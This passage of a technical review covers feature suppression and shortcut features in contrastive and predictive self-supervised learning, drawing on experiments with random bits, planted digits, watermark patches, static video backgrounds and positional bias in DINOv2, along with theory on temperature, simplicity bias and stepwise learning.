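Chen, Luo and Li (2020) built almost exactly this situation in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, using a dataset they called RandBit. They drew a random integer for each image, wrote it in binary, and stored each digit in an extra channel alongside red, green and blue, with the same value at every pixel. SimCLR's augmentations altered only the colour channels, so both views of an image kept the same integer. The number of extra channels set how many irrelevant bits the views shared.

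On MNIST, adding a few bits quickly lowered the probe's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough for the encoder to ignore the colour channels completely, and the damage on ImageNet was similar. Changing the batch size or the form of the contrastive loss did not prevent this, and neither did momentum contrast, which stores earlier representations to use as extra negatives. A lower temperature helped slightly but also made the encoder worse when there were no extra bits. The bit counts slightly overstate the information added, because some images get the same integer by chance.

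Chen, Luo and Li attribute the effect to saturation of the part of the loss that spreads outputs apart. They tested that part alone by removing the term that pulls partners together and training a network on images that contained only $k$ random binary channels. The loss stopped improving after a few bits. Each additional bit requires doubling the batch size, so they estimate that 30 bits would take a batch of more than a billion images, which is larger than most datasets. In the worked example, keeping four negatives with the same 16-bit mark would take about 262,000 candidates.

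The limit on candidates cannot fully explain feature suppression, because BYOL, which uses no negatives, also suffered from it on RandBit in a preliminary check. The researchers gave no figures for this check. The integer makes the two views easy to match while still giving different images different outputs.

A variational autoencoder of the same size lost far less. It compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. If the code held only the random integer, the reconstruction would get the extra channels right and the picture wrong, so the loss would stay high. Saturation therefore comes from the matching task, not from the mere presence of easy bits in the data.

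### Digits as competing features

The network receives the random integers in a form that is unusually easy to use. Chen, Luo and Li used handwritten digits as the competing feature in a second dataset, DigitOnImageNet. They assigned an MNIST digit to each ImageNet photograph and added copies of it at nine fixed positions before cropping and recolouring, so both views were likely to contain it. They controlled the amount of competing information by changing how many different digit images they used in training.

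When there are few different digits, many photographs in a batch carry the same one, so the network must use the photograph itself to find the partner. As the number of different digits grew, the probe became better at recognizing digits and much worse at recognizing ImageNet classes. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head barely affected this trade-off. A ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels kept nearly the same accuracy throughout, so the digits had not made the objects much harder to see.

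The third dataset, MultiDigits, contains two competing features of the same kind. Each image is 112 pixels wide and contains two handwritten digits. The researchers kept one digit at 20 pixels and enlarged the other from 20 to 80. They trained a ResNet-18 on random crops with a batch size of 1,024, then fitted a separate linear probe for each digit size, using images with only one digit.

| Width of the second digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
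|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit, trained with labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Small digit, SimCLR at temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| Small digit, SimCLR at temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Second digit, SimCLR at temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Small digit, untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

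At a temperature of 0.2, the probe's accuracy on the first digit was 98.7% when both digits were the same size. Enlarging the second digit reduced this to 20.3%, not far above the 16.5% of an untrained network, even though the first digit had not changed.

Having several objects in an image is not enough to cause this. In a related experiment, SimCLR's accuracy stayed around 99% with up to eight equal-sized digits on the canvas. The difference in size matters, though the experiment does not show exactly why. A larger digit covers more of the image, more of it survives a random crop, and it shows more of the handwriting that distinguishes one example from another. Both digits have the same ten classes, so the number of bits in the class label cannot explain which digit the network kept.

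Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that their images are not fully realistic. Natural photographs rarely contain two features that vary independently, or a feature that every augmentation preserves perfectly. But their experiments establish that adding one feature can directly stop a network from learning another, because the original feature remained in the images and networks trained with labels still learned it.

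### Watermarked images

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the loss itself as it saturated. In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, they pasted a 10×10-pixel patch of random colours into the top-left corner of every CIFAR-10 image. Each image had its own patch, which appeared in both views. SimCLR's loss soon dropped almost to zero, but it fell much more slowly on the original images. A patch with 300 random colour values practically never repeats, so it can identify an image in a batch of any size.

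They then repeated the test on larger datasets, with patches that covered a ninth of each image. They compared SimCLR with a masked autoencoder and with their own method, the zero-flow encoder. The table gives linear-probe accuracy after training with and without the patches.

| Training images | SimCLR | Masked autoencoder | Zero-flow encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, original | 70.2% | 55.5% | 49.8% |
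| STL-10, with patches | 10.0% | 56.1% | 52.2% |
| ImageNet, original | 15.3% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| ImageNet, with patches | 0.1% | 8.1% | 7.0% |

SimCLR's accuracy fell exactly to chance on STL-10 (10 classes), TinyImageNet (200 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). On TinyImageNet, it fell from 31.1% to 0.5%. The other two methods barely changed, but SimCLR was well ahead of both on the original images, which had no shortcut.

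The zero-flow encoder replaces matching with a test of whether the representation of one view contains all the information that view has about the other. The test uses rectified flow, an image-generation technique that draws random pairs of samples from two distributions and trains a network to predict the direction from the first sample to the second, called the velocity, given a point on the line between them. At the halfway point, the average velocity is zero everywhere exactly when the two distributions are identical, because nothing then indicates which end came from which distribution. Wang, Wang and colleagues apply this to two predictions of the first view, one based on the whole second view and one based only on its representation. If the average velocity at the halfway point is zero, the predictions agree and the representation is *sufficient* in the sense defined earlier. Training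 reduces the velocity near the halfway point while also fitting the flow, and they keep the representation short so that the encoder cannot simply copy the image.

A representation that contains only the patch fails this test, because the rest of the second view would still improve the prediction of the first. The zero-flow encoder still learns the shortcut, however. When the researchers trained decoders to reconstruct watermarked ImageNet images from each encoder's representations, the patch appeared in both sets of reconstructions. SimCLR's showed almost nothing else, while the zero-flow encoder's also showed the rest of the picture.

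InfoNCE's limited number of candidates is a likelier cause of SimCLR's failure than the "greediness of mutual information maximization" that the paper cites, because an exact maximizer would also encode the rest of the image.

The experiment is close to a worst case. A real watermark usually appears on many images, so it rules out fewer candidates than a patch unique to each one. Watermarks occur naturally in image collections, but their effects there need separate evidence. The augmentations were also mild. Every crop kept at least 80% of the image, so the patch usually survived, and the experiment used no colour distortion.

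SimCLR and the zero-flow method also used the same tiny encoder architecture, with three convolutional layers, and trained for only 5,000 steps. SimCLR's 15.3% on the original ImageNet images is far below the 69.3% of the standard version with a ResNet-50. The masked autoencoder used a small vision transformer and a different training schedule, so its robustness may not come from its objective alone. The paper describes the probe's test images as clean. If that means they had no patches, part of SimCLR's drop could come from the difference between training and test images, but the reconstructions show the same loss of content on images with patches.

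### Static backgrounds in video

In video, two moments of one recording can serve as the views, and anything that stays still can act as the mark. *Joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs) learn from such pairs. An encoder represents the current frame, and a predictor network uses that representation and the action taken to predict the next frame's representation. Researchers use JEPAs to build world models, which let a robot compare the likely results of different actions before it moves.

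In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal, SV and colleagues (2022) tested joint embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) on 17-frame videos of a single dot, where the action specified how far the dot moved between frames. The background noise was either random pixels or a CIFAR-10 photograph. It either changed in every frame or stayed fixed throughout a video but differed between videos. They trained one JEPA with SimCLR's loss and another with VICReg's, and probed the representations for the dot's position.

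Both located the dot well when the noise changed in every frame but failed when the noise stayed fixed. Training on a million videos and searching over 100 settings for each type and level of noise did not help. A model trained to reconstruct the pixels could still locate the dot in fixed noise unless the noise was much brighter than the dot.

The paper explains the failure with a simple solution that ignores the dot. The encoder copies some of the background pixels, so its output is $s$ for every frame of a video, and the predictor returns $s$ whatever the action. The prediction error is then zero. The copied pixels vary between videos and are independent of each other, so VICReg's penalties on low variance and high covariance are also zero, provided the noise is strong enough. SimCLR's loss also reaches its minimum in the limit of many negatives, because the outputs in each positive pair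 are identical and the outputs can spread evenly. VICReg doesn't use negatives, so it isn't limited by their number, but its loss still reaches zero before the encoder has learned anything about the dot.

A second experiment shows that the competing feature need not be noise. Sobal and colleagues put three dots in separate colour channels. The actions controlled one dot, another moved unpredictably, and the third stayed still within each video but changed position between videos. With VICReg, the probe's error was 0.066 for the still dot and 0.277 for the controlled dot, on a square with sides of length 1. An untrained network had an error of 0.235 for the controlled dot, so training made its position harder to recover. The reconstruction model captured both positions, with errors of 0.026 and 0.021. The still dot has only two coordinates, so a very simple feature can displace others.

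The still dot was part of what the researchers wanted the network to learn, and a steady feature is often useful. Gulati and Nemenman (2026) point out in *Contrast encodes inductive bias* that the paper that introduced InfoNCE even recommended features that persist over many time steps. They reproduced the moving-dot failure and found it again with a different architecture on real videos of a pendulum. With fixed noise, the pendulum's representations formed a separate cluster for each video instead of a ring ordered by angle. Longer videos did not help, because they contained more examples of the same shortcut.

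Gulati and Nemenman then changed only the negatives. The standard method draws them from other videos, which have different backgrounds. When they drew negatives from other moments of the same video, every candidate had the same fixed noise, and the error fell close to that of a network trained with labels. In the worked example, this would be like giving all 1,024 candidates the same mark. The mark would rule out none of them, and the loss would stay at 10 bits until the network learned something else. This is good evidence that the choice of negatives causes the failure. The remedy worked least well when the noise changed over about the length of a video, and it requires each video to show a wide range of movement.

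Sobal and colleagues acknowledged that their data were artificial, but suggested that a driving model might learn predictable clouds and neglect the traffic. More recent work has found related problems in planning systems. In *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026), a world model built on DINO features planned less reliably when the background changed at test time. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) repeats the fixed-noise test on LeWM, a JEPA world model trained from pixels. With the noise, a linear probe could not recover the position of the robot's gripper or the cube it was handling. *MotionJEPA* (2026) reports that a static wood-grain background substantially lowered LeWM's planning success, especially on two of four simulated tasks. That result may have a different cause if the wood grain was the same in every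 episode, because it would then carry no bits that distinguish one episode from another.

The clearest evidence from real recordings comes from *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which trained world models on DROID, a collection of robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects change between episodes. *H-JEPA* scored each planned arm movement against an expert's, with 100% for an exact match and 0% for an arm that stays still. With the prediction loss and a penalty against collapse, the best setting peaked at 8.4% and later fell below zero. Adding a task that required the network to infer the action from two consecutive representations raised the score to 30.7%. In all fifteen runs without that task, the predictor came to make almost no use of the actions, and replacing them with another episode's actions changed its predictions by less than 5%.

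Zhang and colleagues also prove that no penalty on the overall distribution of single-frame representations can rule out this failure. If backgrounds vary enough between episodes, an encoder can map them to whatever distribution gives a low penalty and still predict the next frame perfectly. The proof covers both VICReg's penalties and the newer one they used. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) adds that static regions usually outnumber moving ones, so a prediction error averaged over the whole image can be low even when the model predicts the movement badly.

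Like the background, a feature that the current state and the action fully determine, such as the position of an arm with no outside disturbances, can give zero prediction error, so the proof does not show that training must choose the background. Which solution the network reaches depends on how it learns. The usual check for collapse does not detect the problem either. In the DROID experiments, the penalty kept the encoder using many of its output dimensions, but without the action task, plans made with the encoder were hardly better than leaving the arm where it was.

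## Which shared feature a network learns first

Saturation explains why a network gains little from a second feature once a first one has lowered the loss, but not which feature it learns first. The exact pattern of a dog's coat could identify a photograph as well as any watermark, so the network could equally well learn the coat pattern first and then gain little from the watermark.

### Predictivity and availability

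A network may learn a shared feature first because the feature identifies the partner well or because it is easy to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties *predictivity* and *availability*. In the supervised classifiers they studied, predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. The counterpart in contrastive training is how well a feature singles out the true partner among the candidates.

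Their artificial datasets let them set the two properties separately. Each example has two hidden numbers, and the sign of each matches the label with a chosen probability, which is that feature's predictivity. They multiplied each number by an amplification factor, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input, and added the two results. Amplification makes a feature a larger part of the input without changing its predictivity, because rescaling a number does not change its sign. They compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, so any extra reliance on the amplified feature had to come from the network or its training.

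When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with depth and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. In images, size can also make a feature more available. When the colours of a circle and a square indicated the label, a ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of a much larger circle, even when that colour was less reliable. This fits the MultiDigits experiment, where the network learned a large digit at the expense of a small one although both had the same ten classes.

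Hermann and colleagues derive the rule that, in a two-layer ReLU network, the feature with the larger product $a\mu$ has more influence. Here $a$ is the feature's amplification and $\mu$ measures how far it separates the two labels. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to $\mu$ of 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive feature has more influence once its amplification is 1.24 times as large as the other's. A linear network shows no such bias. The rule gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, because the derivation assumes a very wide network and little variation within each class, and the difference first appears in a ninth derivative.

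### Colour, shape and texture

Robinson and colleagues studied the competition between features in contrastive training. They used Trifeature, a dataset of 100,000 images that combine ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours in every possible way. Each feature supplies 3.3 bits, so the amount of information cannot explain why a network prefers one over another. Cropping complicates this slightly because it preserves an object's colour but may cut off its outline.

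Thirty-three ResNet-18 encoders were trained with SimCLR without colour augmentations, so they could still use colour to match views of the same image. Encoders with lower loss gave better linear readout of colour but worse readout of shape and texture. Similarly, among seven more encoders trained on STL-digits, a dataset of photographs overlaid with copies of a handwritten digit, those with lower loss were better at recognising the digit and worse at recognising the object in the photograph.

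The 33 encoders differed in their training temperature and in how hard their negatives were, but Robinson and colleagues computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5. Some encoders may therefore have had low losses because they were trained under conditions close to those used to compute the loss. The correlation is also across different encoders, so it does not show that a single encoder gets worse at encoding shape as its loss falls.

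Colour was already easy to read from a randomly initialized encoder. Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen, who created Trifeature, had found a similar pattern in supervised networks, which usually favoured whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to read linearly before training. Probing an untrained network therefore gives a rough measure of a feature's availability.

### How temperature trades one feature for another

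Robinson and colleagues could change which features the encoders represented well by changing the difficulty of the matching task. At high temperatures, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Lowering the temperature improved shape and texture but made colour worse. Hard-negative sampling, which picks more of the negatives that the encoder places close to the view, had the same effect. On STL-digits, the easiest settings left the objects less readable than before training.

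Temperature matters because it changes how the gradient is divided among the negatives. Suppose an encoder relies mainly on colour, so that negatives of the same colour have a similarity of 0.8 to a given view and all others have a similarity of 0. In a batch of 512 images, about 102 of the 1,022 negatives share the view's colour. At a temperature of 0.5, those 102 supply about 35% of the total push away from negatives. At 0.1, they supply 99.7%. Colour cannot separate a view from negatives of the same colour, so at 0.1 nearly all the remaining push favours shape and texture.

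Proposition 2 in the same paper covers the limiting case, in which a positive pair and all its negatives always agree on some set of features $S$. Under the same idealized assumptions as Proposition 1 (independent features on spheres and unlimited negatives), every encoder that minimizes the resulting loss suppresses $S$. In the proof, the loss among images with a given value of $S$ is lowest when both images in a positive pair get the same output and the outputs cover the sphere evenly. The outputs therefore have the same distribution for every value of $S$, so no classifier can recover $S$ from them.

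If every candidate is red, for example, colour can't help find the partner, and any output space used to encode it is wasted. Drawing negatives from the same video works the same way. The drawback is that the encoder drops the shared feature, which may be useful for another task. Real batches never hold a feature exactly constant, so the proposition explains the direction of the trade-off better than its size. The proposition also led Robinson and colleagues to develop implicit feature modification, a method intended to avoid the trade-off.

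### Learning one direction at a time

Temperature and negatives affect which features are useful for matching, but some features would still take longer to learn than others. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved the training process exactly for a simple case. They used a linear encoder $W$ and a simplified version of the Barlow Twins loss,

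$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert W\Gamma W^\top-I\rVert^2$$

where $\Gamma$ averages the products of paired views. Each eigenvector of $\Gamma$ is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue $\gamma$ measures how strongly the two views vary together along that pattern. If a feature has variance $\sigma^2$ and its values in the two views have correlation $\rho$, then $\gamma=\rho\sigma^2$. The eigenvalue therefore combines how prominent a feature is with how well it survives augmentation.

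Let $s_j$ be the encoder's weight on pattern $j$. If the encoder starts out aligned with the leading patterns, the loss splits into separate terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_j(1-\gamma_j s_j^2)^2,\qquad t_j\approx\frac{-\ln\left(\gamma_j s_j(0)^2\right)}{8\gamma_j}$$

The second formula gives the time when the encoder learns pattern $j$ if the initial weights are small. Suppose two patterns have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1, and each starts with a squared weight of one in a million. Learning either one lowers the loss by almost exactly 1, but the encoder learns the first at time 1.7 and the second at time 20. In this model, the encoder therefore learns features in a fixed order even when they lower the loss by nearly the same amount.

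An encoder with $d$ outputs reaches zero loss once it has learned the $d$ leading patterns, and training then stops. Other sets of $d$ patterns would also give zero loss, but the leading set requires the smallest weights because the final weight on a pattern is $1/\sqrt{\gamma_j}$. Simon and colleagues argue informally that training from almost any small starting point follows nearly the same path.

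They extended the solution to infinitely wide networks using the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. The leading patterns are then the top eigenfunctions of a related kernel. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses a similar idea for supervised networks, defining a feature's availability as its alignment with the kernel's top eigenspaces. This alignment determines how quickly training fits the feature.

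Practical networks showed the same stepwise growth. Simon and colleagues trained ResNet-50 encoders on STL-10 with the SimCLR, Barlow Twins and VICReg losses. With small initial weights, the outputs gained one dimension at a time, and the representations in the layers before the output grew in step with them. With ordinary initial weights, the steps were less distinct and sometimes included several dimensions. BYOL did not immediately show the pattern.

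These experiments counted dimensions without identifying what each one encoded, so they do not show directly that a network learns colour before shape. The kernel at the start of training also predicted the final outputs poorly. The kernel after training did better, capturing a little over half of the space the outputs spanned. The order in which a deep network learns features therefore depends partly on how its kernel changes during training.

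### Why small weights can leave out the class

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, connect this preference for small weights to the loss of an intended feature. In their model, an image is a sum of perpendicular directions. One encodes the class, such as dog or cat, and another the subclass, such as fluffy or not. Each image also has one of several irrelevant features, such as a background of grass or forest, and some noise. In the simplest version, augmentation changes only the noise. The encoder is linear with $p$ outputs, and it minimizes the spectral contrastive loss,

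$$\mathcal{L}=-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\right]$$

which rewards similarity between partners and penalizes similarity between negatives.

The first result concerns an encoder with too few outputs to represent every feature. Xue and colleagues rank the features by their variance across the dataset. If the class ranks too low to fit, some encoder with the lowest possible loss still represents it, but the encoder that reaches that loss with the smallest weights gives the class no weight. As in the Barlow Twins model, this is because a feature with a quarter of the variance needs weights twice as large to spread the outputs equally far.

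In the second result, there are so many irrelevant features, such as backgrounds, that almost every image has its own, and augmentation preserves them exactly while slightly disturbing the class. The minimum-weight encoder then does not encode the class, however many outputs it has. The background already identifies each image perfectly, and encoding the class would make the encoder's outputs for an image's two views differ slightly. The remedy is augmentation that disrupts the background.

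The experiments broadly agree. On the RandBit version of MNIST, larger outputs reduced suppression when there were few random bits, but suppression persisted with 15 bits. On a version of CIFAR-100 with one random bit, increasing the width setting from 4 to 128 raised accuracy on the 100 fine classes from 11.7% to 38.5%. Some of that gain may come from the larger network, which would probably also do better on images without the random bit.

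The theorems describe the encoder with the smallest weights, but Xue and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds it. They conjecture that training reaches this encoder because of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to use features that are easy to extract before harder ones. In their simulations, gradient descent on the linear model suppressed the class when a rival feature had more variance. When the two had equal variance, it sometimes suppressed the class and sometimes did not. Researchers still disagree about whether gradient descent on problems of this kind favours small weights or low rank.

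A network can learn a feature early and later lose it. Xue and colleagues also studied supervised contrastive learning, which treats any two images of the same class as a positive pair. It can lead to *class collapse*, in which the representation no longer distinguishes the subclasses. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 using only its 20 broad classes. Accuracy on the 100 fine classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the broad classes did not fall. Positive pairs in this setup often differ in subclass, so encoding the subclass makes them harder to match. Ordinary contrastive training does not discourage encoding the subclass in this way, because the two views in a positive pair come from the same image.

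### Stuck near the minimum, or already there

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, treat suppression as a failure of optimization. They start with an encoder that has the lowest loss possible at its size but too few outputs to keep all the information. They then add more outputs, all set to zero. The similarities between images depend only on dot products, which the zeros do not change, so the loss stays the same. The gradient also remains zero, including in the new outputs. The enlarged encoder is therefore at a stationary point, although it still lacks the information that the small one discarded.

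Li and colleagues show that, under a condition on the curvature, this point is either a saddle point or a local minimum. Gradient descent can leave a saddle point, though perhaps slowly, but it has no downhill direction from a local minimum. They also point out that the loss at this point can be very close to the global minimum, since the best achievable loss changes little beyond about 200 outputs. They therefore added a second objective that requires the representation to predict the input.

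The remaining incentive depends on the temperature. An ideal encoder with 128 outputs might leave half of them at zero and spread its representations evenly over the rest. With unlimited negatives, using all 128 would lower its loss by only 0.02 bits at a temperature of 0.5, but by about 0.55 bits at a temperature of 0.1. This is consistent with Robinson and colleagues' finding that low temperatures help networks learn the harder features.

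Li and colleagues' stationary points also fit the stepwise account. In related linear networks, training slows down each time it passes near a saddle point and speeds up when the network starts learning another direction. An encoder stuck near one of these points could be between steps. If so, more training would help, provided the output has room for another direction and the loss has not saturated.

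That remedy does not work under Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 1 or Xue and colleagues' theorems, because their suppressing encoders already have the lowest possible loss. The accounts also differ on the effect of giving the encoder more outputs. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the old stationary points remain when outputs are added. In the stepwise model, extra outputs let the encoder learn more patterns. Xue and colleagues predict that extra outputs help when limited output space causes the suppression, but not when augmentation preserves the irrelevant feature better than the class.

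The RandBit results support this last prediction, since larger outputs helped with a few bits but not with 15. JEPAs' failure on videos with fixed noise, which persisted despite more data and tuning, also fits it. Suppression probably has more than one cause. In all these accounts, however, the loss value alone does not determine which features an encoder contains. In both the stepwise model and Xue and colleagues' model, learning favours features with high shared variance.

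### Newer theory from supervised learning

Work from 2026 has made the idea of simplicity bias more precise, but it studies supervised learning, so applying it to contrastive training requires some caution. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. For a model $p$ and $N$ examples, the cost to minimize is

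$$L(p)+N\,D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example caused by its imperfect predictions. Suppose a shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 10,000 bits and wastes none. The shortcut is cheaper up to 30,000 examples, and the intended rule is cheaper beyond that.

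Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with two competing clues to the label, colour and a small watermark. Colour was simple but unreliable, and networks switched from it to the digit's shape as the dataset grew. The watermarks were more predictive but came from a bank of random patterns, so networks had to learn many patterns to use them. With enough data, networks switched from shape to the watermarks. The dataset sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the theory's predictions. The theory assumes that a model uses one feature at a time, but the networks switched gradually.

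More data can therefore remove a simple shortcut and later introduce a complicated one. Contrastive training may protect less against complicated shortcuts than classification does, because a classifier has to learn which label goes with each watermark, while a contrastive network only has to detect that two views carry the same watermark.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a two-layer ReLU network trained on data with an intended feature and a shortcut. The label depends on the intended feature, which is whether two input coordinates are equal, so neither coordinate is informative by itself. The shortcut is a third coordinate that matches the label in all but a small fraction of examples. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. The network soon classifies most examples correctly,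 so their gradients shrink and the intended feature nearly stops growing.

When the exceptions are rare enough, the trained network gets almost all of them wrong, even with enough data that it would have learned the intended rule had there been no shortcut. The proof requires the fraction of exceptions to shrink as the number of input dimensions grows. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a larger, constant fraction, some neurons later learned the intended rule while others kept the shortcut.

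In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found that a saturated shortcut can even help a network learn the intended rule. They trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd or even. When the shortcut matched the label in half the training examples, which is chance level, none of 30 two-layer models with two attention heads learned the intended rule. When it matched in 90%, 23 of the 30 did. But among one-layer models with one head, the number that learned the rule fell from 10 to none.

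Chou and Hoang suggest that once a network has used the shortcut to fit most examples, the exceptions dominate the gradient and push the network to reorganize if it is capable enough. Their evidence is correlational. In contrastive training, the exceptions are views whose negatives share the shortcut. A 16-bit mark leaves very few of these and a patch unique to each image leaves none, so even a more capable network would have few or no exceptions to learn from.

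## Position, texture and watermarks in image pretraining

Researchers deliberately added most of the shortcuts described so far, including the colour patches that reduced SimCLR's accuracy to chance, so their effects were easy to measure. Ordinary photographs also contain irrelevant features, but the evidence about these is less direct. Researchers can usually show that an encoder represents such a feature, but it is much harder to show that the encoder represents other features less well as a result.

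### Colour fringes that reveal a patch's position

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) found an early example of a shortcut feature by accident in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*. They trained their network to predict position, not to maximize mutual information. The network received a 96-by-96-pixel patch from a photograph and a second patch from one of the eight neighbouring positions. It encoded each patch separately and then classified which position the second one came from. The researchers hoped this task would teach the network about objects, because recognizing a cat's ear in one patch and its muzzle in the other would reveal their relative position.

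Doersch et al. (2015) trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches from the same photograph. They reasoned that if the network had to tell a real neighbour from a patch of another photograph, colour and lighting would be enough. Contrastive training uses almost exactly that task, and SimCLR seemed to rely on colour when cropping was its only augmentation.

"Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction" trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches from the same image. A gap of 48 pixels separated the patches so that an edge or texture could not simply continue from one into the other, and each patch was shifted at random by up to 7 pixels in case a long line crossed the gap. The network still found a clue in chromatic aberration, which occurs because a lens focuses different colours slightly differently. In some cameras, the green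 part of the image comes out a little smaller than the red and blue parts, which leaves green and magenta fringes that point towards or away from the centre. A network that detects these fringes can work out where each patch was in the frame, and therefore their relative position.

Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when they looked up the nearest neighbours of patches in the representation. For some patches, the neighbours came from the same place in the frame, whatever they showed. To check whether position could be predicted from a patch alone, the researchers trained a separate network to predict a patch's absolute coordinates. It was not very accurate overall, but on the tenth of photographs where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

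One of their remedies removes the green–magenta component of every pixel. With $a=(-1,2,-1)$ as the green–magenta axis in red, green and blue coordinates, a pixel $p$ becomes

$$p'=p-\frac{p\cdot a}{a\cdot a}\,a$$

Pure green, for example, turns grey. This raised the error on the best tenth of photographs from 0.255 to 0.321, which removed a little over half of the network's advantage over guessing. Ordinary content may explain some of the remaining advantage, since sky is usually at the top and ground at the bottom.

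The other remedy replaces two of the three colour channels with faint noise. After pretraining, the network scored 45.7% or 46.3%, depending on the remedy, at detecting objects in Pascal VOC 2007, a standard benchmark. It scored 39.8% without pretraining, and a similar network pretrained with ImageNet labels scored 54.2%. Doersch and colleagues gave no detection score for a network pretrained without a colour remedy, so their results don't show how much the fringes lower the score. The position task was hard with the fringes suppressed: the network chose the right position 38.4% of the time on new photographs, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and people did about as well as the network.

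The remedies also have drawbacks. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, point out that a network can't learn colour combinations, which matter for tasks such as identifying birds, if it never receives the colours together. They blurred only the colour information and left the brightness sharp, which smears out the fringes but preserves most colour patterns. They also turned some photographs upside down and made the orientation part of the answer. A fringe that indicates the upper left of an upright photograph indicates the lower right of an inverted one, so a network that used only fringes would be wrong half the time. Together with several changes unrelated to colour, these measures raised accuracy on later classification tasks by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points. Mundhenk and colleagues also doubted that the random shifts helped much, because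 a convolutional network can line up simple patterns at any offset.

Models could also use shortcuts to solve other early training tasks. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) lists prominent lines, grid patterns, and traces of resizing and compression. After 2015, researchers who proposed a new task usually also proposed ways to counter its shortcuts.

The results of Doersch and colleagues' position task apply only partly to contrastive training. Two random crops usually come from different places in the frame, so they don't reliably share a position. They do come from the same camera, however, and the strength of the color fringes could help to match them. The experiment can't show whether a contrastive network would use fringe strength in this way.

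### Position in modern patch features

Position has also appeared as a shortcut in recent encoders, for a different reason. A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of patches and outputs a vector for each one. It also receives a code for each patch's position in the grid. DINOv2's student and teacher networks both receive these codes, so their outputs for a patch can match partly because of its position, regardless of what the image shows.

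In *Franca*, Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in a trained DINOv2 encoder. They ran it on photographs of everyday scenes from COCO and sorted the patch vectors into about 65,000 clusters. For each cluster, they calculated the entropy of its patches' locations. A cluster based on content should usually have high entropy because its patches are scattered across the frame. Many of DINOv2's clusters had low entropy because their patches came from nearly the same place in every photograph.

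Their removal step, RASA, works on an encoder that has already finished training. It fits a linear predictor of each patch's row and column, which picks out two directions in the representation. It then turns these into perpendicular unit vectors, $u_r$ and $u_c$, and removes them from every patch vector $z$:

$$z\leftarrow z-(z\cdot u_r)\,u_r-(z\cdot u_c)\,u_c$$

Position may still be predictable from what remains, so the procedure is repeated with a new predictor until the prediction error levels off, typically within nine rounds. Venkataramanan and colleagues used eight rounds, which remove at most 16 of the 768 dimensions in their smallest model. The rounds combine into a single matrix that can be merged into the encoder's last layer, so the corrected encoder runs as fast as the original.

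Positional bias should do the most harm when a program labels a patch by looking up similar patches in annotated images, because it may find a patch from the same position instead of one that shows the same thing. Venkataramanan and colleagues tested this kind of labelling on ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, using versions of DINOv2 that they had retrained. After RASA and extra training at high resolution, the overlap score rose from 33.5% to 37.9% for the larger version and from 30.0% to 32.4% for the smaller one. Classifying whole images by their nearest neighbours became slightly less accurate, falling from 82.1% to 80.7% for the larger version. The comparison combines RASA with the extra training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of positional bias.

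DINOv2's patch features encode position as well as objects, which distorts comparisons between patches. The features are still good enough for segmentation, so position has not displaced the objects in the way that the planted backgrounds displaced the digits. Positional information may even be useful for some purposes, and RASA removes only the part that a linear predictor can find. The initial analysis in *Franca* suggests that DINOv3 still has the positional bias.

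### Texture and shape

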